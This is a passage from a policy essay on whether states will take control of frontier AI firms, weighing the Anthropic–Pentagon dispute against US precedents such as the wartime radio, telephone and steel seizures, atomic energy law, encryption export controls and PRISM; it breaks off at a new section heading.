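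AI is more like the satellite service than a fighter aircraft. An air force that has bought an aircraft can usually choose where to fly it, but a firm that runs its model on its own or rented machines may be able to refuse a particular request. How dangerous this is for the state depends on the contract. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's agreement did not let it cut the military off suddenly, even if it strongly objected to how the military was using the model.

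States have long tolerated private suppliers of this kind, such as Starlink, Palantir and weapons makers like Anduril. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* names Musk and Karp as possible losers from the dispute because officials could use the same arbitrary power against them. None of these companies trains soldiers to fight for it or claims authority over the armed forces. A government can usually manage its dependence on them by finding a second supplier or writing a stricter contract.

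Chips are the closest commercial parallel, and Thompson raised them on TBPN. Robert Noyce, a founder of the American chip industry, chose to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it. Government orders were guaranteed, but the government would take the intellectual property and buy only limited quantities. Designing and making chips cost so much upfront that Noyce needed the largest possible market. Thompson thinks the same economics apply even more strongly to AI. He put the industry's investment at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, approaching a trillion, while government contracts were worth single-digit billions. A state that cut an AI firm off from its other customers would have to replace most of the money that pays for the next model.

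### A bomb or an industrial revolution?

Patel agrees that the government would not tolerate a company that was the only one able to make nuclear weapons and claimed a veto over their use. But he thinks AI is less like a bomb, which does one job, than like industrialization, which changed the whole economy and had thousands of uses. Industrialization also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombardment and eventually nuclear weapons. Patel argues that free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, rather than by giving the government control of every factory. He would treat AI the same way, with laws against acts such as cyberattacks and laws on what the government itself may do with AI.

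His history slightly oversimplifies, because industrial societies left factories in private hands but kept emergency powers to direct them. As he mentions elsewhere in the essay, the Defense Production Act helped President Truman keep steel mills and ammunition factories running for the Korean War. The parallel with industrialization therefore supports private ownership in normal times better than it supports complete independence from the state.

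The journalist Derek Thompson suggests a compromise in an interview about the nuclear comparison. He likens AI to a factory that makes many products, some as harmless as a better spreadsheet and others with military or dangerous uses. He thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons holds only for the latter. Like the replies to Huang's objection, this supports restricting a single capability, such as hacking, rather than AI as a whole.

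### Why single out one firm?

Wiblin argues that if officials had concluded that AI firms were building something as dangerous as private nuclear weapons, they would have looked at the whole industry, because a looser contract with OpenAI or xAI does nothing to stop either company from becoming dangerously powerful. They would also have made rules against incompetent development and leaks to China, asked Congress for new powers, and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company, Anthropic, over the terms of a contract. Wiblin also says that the government later accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending a contract, though it had called the same conditions unacceptable from Anthropic.

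A defender of Thompson could reply that Anthropic was the firm that had openly refused, so the government could punish it to warn the others without acting against them. Thompson said something close to this on TBPN, where he said he thought the aim was to hurt Anthropic because a firm that would not be subservient could not be allowed to build a power base. This reply explains why officials would choose Anthropic, but not why they would then give a rival similar terms, if Wiblin is right about those terms. A government that was angry at a supplier, or wanted to win a contract dispute, could have done the same things without believing that AI was like a nuclear weapon. The episode shows that officials will coerce an AI firm, but it is weak evidence that they did so for Thompson's reasons.

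The existence of rivals also weakens the case for coercion. Patel points out that the Pentagon could have signed a voluntary contract with any of half a dozen other developers. But competition limits what a firm can achieve by refusing on principle. Patel expects that within about a year of any refusal by the leading firms, open-weight models will be good enough to do the work they refused, and a government that wants to analyse camera footage does not need the best model.

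### The fear of obedient AI

Patel's deeper objection is to what a state might do once it had control. A government already has a monopoly on force, and AI could give it a workforce that never questions an order. He estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. A cheap open model could analyse a frame from each of them every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the cost of a given level of AI continued to fall tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same analysis would cost about $300 million a year two years later. Much of this surveillance would be legal, because Americans have no constitutional protection for data they have shared with a bank or phone company.

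People sometimes prevent disasters by disobeying. Patel cites the East German border guards who did not fire on the crowds in 1989 and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Perfectly obedient AI would remove that safeguard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it insane to expect the US government to let a start-up develop superintelligence. Patel agrees that entrusting such a technology to private companies is alarming, but does not think handing it to the Pentagon or the White House would be better.

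This reply to Thompson works only against the view that states *ought* to take control. If anything, it supports his prediction that they will, since a workforce that always obeys is worth more to a government than one that might refuse.

### Access, a veto and ownership

People who cite Thompson's argument often treat three predictions as one: that a state will want guaranteed access to the best models, that it will want a veto over their use, and that it will want to own the firms.

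The prediction that states will seek assured access to AI assumes the least about its power, and it would hold even if AI turned out to be only a very good office tool. A state needs only to find a model useful and to worry that a supplier might withhold it. Armies want assured supplies of fuel for the same reason, without believing that fuel rivals the power of the state. A government can secure access with a long-term contract, a second supplier or a copy of the model on its own machines, and in an emergency it can fall back on a law such as the Defense Production Act.

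The word "veto" covers two different demands. First, a government may want to remove a supplier's limits on how the government itself uses a model. This matters only if the government cares about a use the supplier forbids, and even then it can switch if another firm will sell a comparable model without the restriction. It has reason to force or punish the first supplier only if there is no good substitute, or if officials regard the refusal itself as a challenge to their authority, which is Thompson's fourth premise. Second, a government may want to decide what *other* customers can do with a model. It has reason to do this only if the model has a capability that is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the danger need not be on the scale of a nuclear weapon. The hacking skills of current models already give officials a reason to care who has access.

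State ownership requires far more. The model would have to give its holder enough power to rival the state, comparable models would have to be limited to a few firms, and contracts, rules and vetoes would have to be too weak to control those firms. Officials would also need to believe that they could run the firm without losing the staff and customers it needs for its next model. Thompson does not go as far as ownership. Under his first option Anthropic remains a private company that obeys the government, and under his second the government might ruin it without owning any of it. Sanders's bill does call for ownership, but partly to give the public a share of the profits. That aim depends on how much money AI makes, not on whether it resembles a weapon.

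If AI is very useful but not comparable to nuclear weapons, Thompson's argument still supports a strong state interest in reliable supply, in freedom from suppliers' restrictions and in control over a few dangerous capabilities, but it no longer shows that a state cannot tolerate a firm that refuses its requests. A government that can buy a similar model elsewhere can tolerate a refusal, much as it tolerated a chipmaker that would not design chips to order.

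This would change if one firm had a lead that nobody could close. Open-weight models lag the leading models only briefly, which suggests that no firm has such a lead now, though AI that speeds up its own development could give one to a firm. Although Patel distrusts the state, he says that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that organisation to be a private company.

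## When have governments taken over private technology, and when did they hand it back?

Predictions about AI firms can be tested against what governments did with earlier technologies that mattered to their power. The United States is a useful case because it has usually left such technologies in private hands, so the exceptions stand out. Between 1917 and 1952, its government took control of radio stations, telephone and telegraph networks, and steel mills. In the same period, it helped create a private radio company and kept atomic energy for itself.

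### Radio stations, 1917

By 1912 only one important American radio company was left, and it was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi. In December 1916 Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, asked Congress to buy all the commercial stations within two years, arguing that the government had to own them before the first hint of war. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, part of a history of naval communications, recounts that Marconi, leading engineers and most of the amateur associations opposed the plan. It was still in committee when the United States entered the First World War.

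The Radio Act of 1912 let President Wilson close radio stations or take temporary control of them "in time of war or public peril or disaster", and he did so on 6 April 1917, the day the country went to war. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, closed the rest and made amateurs take down their antennas. The Navy also broke a deadlock over patents. Several parties held patents on parts of the vacuum tube, a key component of radio sets, so none of them could freely make a good one. The government accepted liability for infringement, which let manufacturers use one another's inventions.

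The Navy seized some stations, whose owners kept their title, and bought others. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the commercial shore stations. Daniels asked Congress to make the monopoly permanent. A congressman rebuked him for buying the stations after the committee had declined to approve the purchase, and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved his bill. The seized stations went back to their owners on 1 March 1920, almost three years after the takeover. The Navy still owned most of the coastal stations, and Congress let it carry commercial messages from them where private companies offered no adequate service.

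### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918

Albert Burleson, who ran the Post Office, had argued since 1913 that the government should own the telephone and telegraph systems. He got his chance in the summer of 1918, when telegraph operators threatened to strike against Western Union. Burleson told Congress that a stoppage could damage the war effort and that government control would keep spies off the wires. The House passed a resolution allowing the takeover by 222 votes to 4, and it became law on 16 July, less than three weeks after its introduction. Its supporters described it as a power to hold in reserve, and President Wilson had promised to use it only if the operators struck. The operators had already called off their strike, but Wilson still took over the wires from the end of July.

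President Wilson's *A Proclamation* (1918) quotes the resolution, which allowed control only until the formal conclusion of peace and required the government to compensate the owners. The proclamation left the companies' directors, managers and staff in place and let the companies keep paying dividends. The Post Office had nobody else who could run a telephone network. In October Burleson signed a contract with AT&T, the largest telephone company, in which the government agreed to maintain the company's dividend of eight dollars a share and bear any losses. In December he handed operations to a board of industry executives.

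AT&T's shareholders therefore kept their company, their income and most of their managers. They lost the authority to set prices, but Burleson usually gave AT&T the prices it wanted. The Commercial Cable Company fared worse. When it refused to combine its Atlantic cables with those of its chief rival, Western Union, Burleson took control of the cables away from its officers and directors.

Burleson believed in a single national system and approved 34 mergers of competing telephone companies. Janson and Yoo think this policy helped AT&T regain its dominance. Its market share had fallen below half by 1907 but reached 80% by 1934. The 34 mergers can explain only part of that recovery, but AT&T did come out of a year under government control with higher prices and fewer rivals.

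Those higher prices did much to end government control. Customers had expected to pay less because the government didn't need to make a profit. Burleson instead introduced installation fees, raised long-distance rates by 20% and approved increases in local rates. Regulators in ten states obtained injunctions, but the Supreme Court overturned them in June 1919 by eight votes to one, holding that Congress's war power extended even to local telephone charges. Even with the higher rates, the government lost about $13 million. By then AT&T, the smaller companies, the state regulators and the unions all wanted the wires returned to private control. The congressman who had sponsored the resolution said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates. Control ended at midnight on 31 July 1919, after exactly one year.

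Burleson lost the wires because he ran out of allies, not because the resolution's time limit expired. That limit alone would have let the Post Office keep them for longer, since the Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

Janson and Yoo add an economic reason. In the first quarter of 1919 AT&T installed 168,000 telephones, each of which needed about $150 of new capital, or some $25 million in three months. A private company can raise such sums by selling shares, while a government must tax, borrow or charge more. They conclude that state operation works best where the technology is stable and needs little new investment. Frontier AI fits that description poorly. One year of war is limited evidence for so general a rule, however. AT&T's vice president told Congress that the company's wages had risen by about half during the war and that the price of copper had doubled for a time.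 He blamed the losses on rates that rose too slowly, not on Burleson's management, though he had an interest in persuading Congress to allow higher rates.

### The founding of RCA, 1919

The Navy could not get its own radio monopoly, so it tried to get an American company to dominate radio instead. In early 1919, Marconi offered General Electric (GE) more than $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, machines that could send radio signals reliably across an ocean, and wanted exclusive use of the design. Naval officers feared that the deal would let Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, dominate radio as well.

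According to *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), two officers, Bullard and Hooper, met GE's directors in April 1919 and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also told Owen Young, a GE director and its chief lawyer, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. The evidence for Wilson's involvement is thin, because nobody scrutinized it until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead. The directors broke off the sale, although GE had spent over $1 million on the alternator and had no other buyer.

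The officers then suggested that GE start a company to operate the machines. Together they drafted a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly on long-distance radio. Daniels would not commit to it because he was uneasy about creating a monopoly and still hoped for government ownership. GE went ahead without him and bought out the British shareholding in Marconi's American subsidiary. The British parent was reluctant to sell, but agreed partly because its directors thought Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was founded on 17 October 1919 and took over the subsidiary's stations, staff and patents.

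No statute required any of this. RCA addressed the government's main concern in its own articles by allowing only US citizens to be directors or officers and limiting foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. It also invited the president to name a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and Bullard took the seat. The Navy next pressed GE and AT&T to share their vacuum tube patents, which they did in July 1920. RCA's patents thus came from private companies. The Navy kept more than 140 of its own because it would license them only to companies that licensed theirs in return, and RCA refused.

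The arrangement had no end date. RCA stayed American and private, but the Navy soon found it had little say in how the company behaved. RCA would not sell vacuum tubes to competing operators, or to shipowners who did not also take its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper wrote to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly of radio apparatus, and Young asked him to be patient. RCA relaxed its terms in 1922 but attached conditions. Janson and Yoo call RCA a government-sanctioned monopoly, which is true of its origins, but the government did not gain much control over whom the company served by deciding who could own it.

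### Atomic energy, 1946 and 1954

The US government controlled atomic energy from the start. Companies such as DuPont ran plants for the Manhattan Project under contract, but the government owned the plants and what they made. In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress had to decide who should control the technology in peacetime. The findings in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describe the bomb's military importance as evident, but call civilian use "a field in which unknown factors are involved", with social and economic effects that could not yet be determined.

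Congress responded by creating a state monopoly under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and, apart from small research facilities, the plants that produced it. The act classed information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power as Restricted Data, which was secret from the start, whoever discovered it, unless the commission released it. Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful solely for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for compensation. Owners of other patents could not enforce them against people using their inventions for these purposes.

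The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. The Eisenhower administration wanted private money for nuclear power and feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would offer the technology to other countries first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence and hold patents on civilian inventions. It kept the secrecy category and the bar on weapons patents. The commission still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies until Congress changed that rule in 1964. The 1954 act, much amended, is still the basis of American nuclear regulation, according to the National Academies Press' *The McMahon Act*.

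This history is an imperfect precedent for AI. In 1946 almost nobody outside the government had an atomic business. Congress cancelled some patents but did not have to take running companies from their shareholders or cut off millions of customers. Nuclear materials were also scarce and bulky, unlike model weights. To gain a similar monopoly over AI, a government would have to take away something that private firms had built and much of the economy used.

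The secrecy rules are a closer parallel because they show that Congress was willing to control knowledge itself, including knowledge a private scientist might produce without government money. The 1954 settlement, which kept weapons in state hands but allowed private power stations, also resembles proposals to restrict particular AI capabilities while leaving the firms alone. But separating power reactors from bombs was easier than separating a model's useful skills from its dangerous ones.

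### The steel mills, 1952

President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, which Congress had never declared. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April 1952 after a long dispute over pay. Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, and on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the shareholders still owned the companies.

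Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that Truman could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to send the workers back to work for eighty days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, and many people saw it as hostile to labour. The union had also already delayed its strike for more than eighty days at the government's request, so Truman had some reason to think that another delay would be unfair. Other statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property, but the government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not met their conditions. They called the Defense Production Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

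The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. In the majority opinion in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Black (1952) agreed with the owners that the president had made law, which is Congress's job, despite the government's reply that he had acted to avert a national catastrophe. Black also rejected the claim that command of the armed forces allowed Truman to seize private property to stop a labour dispute. The government gave up the mills after 55 days, and the workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

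The majority did not agree on how far a president's power extends. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, points out that only Black and one other justice insisted on specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

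- Where Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and all that Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on abstract law.
- Where the act conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. He wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him and denies it to Congress.

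Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had laid down ways to deal with such emergencies and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during labour disputes.

A president who seized an AI firm today without a new law would face the same test. The president's lawyers would probably say that Congress has never addressed the seizure of AI firms, which would put the seizure in the zone of twilight. The firm could answer that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953 while renewing the act's powers over contracts and materials. That answer is strong because it resembles the reasoning that defeated Truman, though a court might give more weight to a foreign threat than to a strike.

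Winning in court might not restore an AI firm's position. Steel companies got the same mills back after 55 days of government control in 1952, but officials who took over an AI firm could copy its model weights in an afternoon. Even if a judge ordered them to delete the copies, the firm would have trouble checking that they had.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Circumstances | Authority from Congress | Length of state control | Ownership afterwards |
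|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | Entry into the First World War | Yes, a 1912 law | Almost 3 years | Seized stations returned to their owners; the Navy kept most coastal stations |
| Telephone and telegraph | War and a threatened strike | Yes, a 1918 resolution | 1 year | Private throughout |
| RCA | Proposed sale to a British firm after the armistice | None | No takeover | Passed from mainly British to American private owners |
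| Atomic energy | Peacetime, after a wartime state project | Yes, the 1946 act | 8 years for reactors; no end for weapons | Private reactors allowed from 1954 |
| Steel mills | Korean War and a threatened strike | None | 55 days | Private throughout |

In each of these cases where the government took over running businesses, the country was at war, but the takeovers were not always closely tied to the war. The Post Office took over the telephones fifteen months after the United States entered the war and less than four months before the armistice, and Daniels and Burleson had both wanted government ownership before the fighting gave them an argument for it. Congress also created a government monopoly over atomic energy in peacetime, but the state already held that technology.

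Congress had authorized every takeover that lasted more than a few weeks. The only seizure without its approval failed, but that is a single case, and it depended on judges willing to rule against a president in wartime. Congressional approval may not be hard to get in an emergency, as the 222 votes for the 1918 resolution suggest. The Navy needed no approval to stop GE's sale because GE agreed.

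None of the wartime seizures ended in full nationalization. Shareholders kept the telephone companies and the steel mills throughout. In radio, the government gained lasting ownership through purchases, not through the seizure. Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government returned them to private control in March 1920.

These cases, however, are all famous and all American. Historians write more about seizures that happened than about ones officials considered and then abandoned, so the cases cannot show how often a government takes over an important technology. They may also be misleading about how often it gives one back. Britain nationalized its telephones in 1911, in peacetime, and the Canadian province of Manitoba had done so a few years earlier. By 1913, according to Janson and Yoo, the United States was the only major country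 without a publicly owned telephone system. Most of the others kept theirs state-owned until the privatizations that began in the 1980s.

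## How have governments constrained technologies that stayed in private hands?

A government can limit what owners do with a technology without taking it from them. Since the Second World War, the United States has forbidden inventors to publish their work, restricted exports of software and satellites, and obtained private messages from the companies that carried them. Some of these controls lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a few years.

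### Secrecy orders on patents

An inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works. Because enemies could read what was published, Congress let patent officials keep some applications secret during both world wars. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power to peacetime.

When somebody files a patent application, a screening group at the Patent Office compares it with a list of sensitive subjects and sends any match to a defence agency. The current list is secret. The most recent one the public can read in full dates from 1971, and Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, found that it includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons.

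If a federal agency decides that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. While it is in force, the inventor gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. An inventor who deliberately discloses it can face a fine of up to $10,000 or two years in prison, and can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce, but often without knowing what the objection was.

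An inventor can ask the agency for compensation once examiners have found that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who makes no claim at that stage can sue after the patent is granted. Either way, the inventor has to prove a loss. The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, points out that this is hard when the order has kept the product off the market. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

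The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Officials issued 356 new orders over the preceding year, none to private inventors. Hansen put the total at 6,543 in February 2026 and counted 18 orders on private inventors in the 2025 fiscal year. The Patent Office receives about half a million applications a year, so the risk to an ordinary inventor is tiny. Most orders cover work that the government did itself or paid for.

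Courts have hardly tested whether the act is constitutional. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles and argued that a secrecy order on it violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force lifted the order before the court ruled, so the judge found that there was no longer any restriction to challenge. The government later paid them $63,000. Nestor calls inventors' position a Catch-22, because those still under an order can say very little about their case.

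The act's larger gap is that it reaches only people who apply for patents. A director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that if one inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". An AI firm can avoid the act even more easily by keeping its training methods as trade secrets.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Before the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity. Then the United States adopted a standard for civilian use, and university researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a key in private.

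The NSA tried to contain cryptography research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also had a secrecy order put on a University of Wisconsin professor's patent application, but withdrew the order after protests. It hoped for legal powers like those over atomic secrets, but got only a proposal that researchers submit their papers voluntarily.

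The government had more success with exports. Its rules classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an individual licence that named the foreign customer, and getting one could take months. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how this also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. A stronger version for the home market cost extra, had to work with the weaker one, and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, although no law restricted what Americans could use at home.

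In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The civilian standard used 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching them all would take about 65,000 times longer. Even 40-bit encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to check whether a message is worth recording.

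In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He could legally share it with other Americans, but copies soon spread abroad, and in 1993 US Customs opened an investigation. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge the book. Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in 1996 without giving a reason.

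In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies would store a copy of the key and release it to the police if a court agreed, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip was voluntary, and few people bought it. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could use the chip's encryption without leaving the police a usable key.

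Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, also challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they allowed exports of hash functions, which detect changes to a file, but not of encryption. He wrote a short program that turned a hash function into encryption, and in 1995 he sued for the right to publish it. The following year Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. In November 1996 President Clinton moved oversight of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which controls dual-use goods. Patel struck down the new rules too, but the government won a stay while it appealed.

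An appeals panel agreed with Patel in May 1999, but the court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department issued new rules on 14 January 2000 that let companies export most encryption products, with keys of any length, after a technical review.

### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the export rules when no appeal ruling against them was in effect, so the courts did not force this change. Another judge had dismissed a similar case brought by the engineer Phil Karn, who wanted to export a diskette of source code already sold abroad in a printed book. The litigation still put pressure on the government, which risked a precedent protecting all software as speech. The rules of January 2000 also exempted most published source code from licensing, close to what Bernstein had requested.

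Foreign supply is a stronger explanation. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Diffie and Landau note that the munitions rules took no account of such competition, so officials could refuse a licence even when the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. In such cases, the American company lost the sale and the buyer could still get encryption.

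Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, argue that the industry's fear for its growth abroad ended key escrow. They rely partly on interviews with about a dozen participants in the dispute, and acknowledge that some may have been defending their own records or unable to discuss classified matters. They also cite a 2003 study that gave more weight to Congress, where a bill to liberalise encryption would have ended Clipper if the White House had not. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, credit a coalition of companies, privacy campaigners and technologists. These accounts are compatible, because the companies were lobbying Congress about their lost sales.

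Officials may also have cared less about encryption because they had other ways to read messages. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency spent about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. The programme shows that the NSA adapted to encryption, but the documents are too recent to establish that it was already counting on such methods in 2000.

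The most convincing explanation for why the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption is that foreign customers could buy elsewhere, and the American companies losing sales had become central to the economy. The controls had nonetheless kept strong encryption out of most commercial products for about twenty years. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites' software still supported the weak export versions and that attackers could force the sites to use them.

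### Companies that handed over messages

The US government has also read private messages with the help of the companies that carry them. Under Project SHAMROCK, which began in 1945, RCA (a radio company the Navy had helped create), ITT and Western Union gave the Army, and later the NSA, copies of international telegrams without a warrant. No law required this. The companies' executives feared prosecution, and in 1947 sought and received reassurance from the defence secretary, James Forrestal. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month. The project ended in 1975, while a Senate committee was investigating the intelligence agencies. It lasted thirty years partly because only three companies had to agree to it and keep it secret.

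In 1978 Congress created a special court to supervise surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. A 2007 law allowed the government to demand foreigners' messages from internet companies without individual warrants. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the demands violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and lost in the surveillance court in April 2008. When Yahoo asked to delay complying until its appeal was decided, the government requested a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The total would have reached about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The public learned of the proposed fine only in 2014.

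The NSA called this kind of collection PRISM. Officials send a company an identifier for a foreign target, such as an email address, and the company must hand over the target's messages. Snowden's documents named nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers. The disclosures embarrassed them but did not end the programme, which rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The number of people and organisations targeted under it rose again in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*.

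After Snowden's disclosures, technology companies had a commercial reason to show customers that they could resist the government. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that the company could no longer extract most of the data on a locked phone for the police. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. To comply, Apple would have had to write software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* traces this dispute back to the arguments over Clipper.

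The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple refused, arguing that the act could not force a company to build a tool to defeat its own security. Later that month, a judge in New York sided with Apple in a separate case. Then, the day before a hearing in California, the FBI announced that an outside party had offered a way into Farook's phone, and it soon dropped the case. No higher court ruled on Apple's argument. A 2018 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI specialists had barely begun asking outside contractors for help when the bureau went to court.

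The government asked Yahoo for messages the company already held, but it wanted Apple to write new software. For a closed AI model, an order to hand over customers' conversations would resemble the Yahoo case. An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests would be closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple, and the law on that kind of order is much less settled.

### Satellites

The dispute over satellites began with launches from China, where American companies could put communications satellites into orbit cheaply. In 1996 President Clinton moved the last of these satellites from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. Engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral had meanwhile helped investigate Chinese rocket failures, and a congressional inquiry concluded that their advice could improve China's missiles. Congress responded by returning commercial satellites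 and their parts to the munitions list in March 1999.

The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing then fell. Estimates range from about 60% to more than 80% for the late 1990s, and from a quarter to a half for a decade later, depending on the measure used. American manufacturers blamed the controls, which could require a licence even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The rules also covered satellites built abroad if they contained controlled American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a European company, offered satellites that it said had no such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

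But demand for communications satellites also slumped when the telecommunications boom ended in about 2000, and mergers had made European manufacturers stronger competitors. Customers order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can move a country's market share by many percentage points. The controls probably explain some of the American decline, but the market-share figures cannot show how much.

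The controls worked fairly well at keeping Western satellites off Chinese rockets. Even the European satellites advertised as independent of American controls turned out to contain controlled American parts. In 2013 one supplier, Aeroflex, settled with the State Department over those parts, and Thales Alenia Space abandoned the product. China still improved its rockets without American customers. A law passed in January 2013 let the president relax the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction in 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

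### What made control hold

These controls worked best where a few companies supplied the technology, it depended on something physical that officials could watch, the government was a major customer, and buyers had no foreign substitute. AI firms meet the first two conditions much better than the last two.

Only a few firms train frontier models, and most keep the weights private, so the government can reach a model's users through one company, as it could with Yahoo's email. Open-weight models are more like PGP, which the government could not have recalled by issuing an order to its author.

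AI also has a physical bottleneck that encryption lacked. A home computer could run PGP, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of chips, almost all made by one company in Taiwan. The satellite rules show how a government can use its control of components to influence what foreign companies sell. Controlling chips works less well once a model has been trained, because the model is easy to copy and takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

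As a customer, the government has less power over AI firms than over the contractors whose inventions are held in the secrecy system, because AI firms rely mainly on private customers. The contractors accept secrecy as part of the job, but AI firms, like the software companies of the 1990s, have a strong commercial reason to oppose rules that would drive foreign customers to a competitor.

Foreign substitutes for frontier models arrive late, so a control on an American model can keep a new capability scarce for the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up. That is more than the encryption rules could achieve by the late 1990s. After that, the control increasingly drives customers away from American firms without denying the capability to anyone. During the Cold War, the United States reduced this problem by agreeing on export restrictions with its allies through a committee called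 COCOM. That would be harder with AI, because the main foreign suppliers are in China, one of the countries COCOM's restrictions targeted.

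## Can a government dictate how its military uses a private firm's AI?

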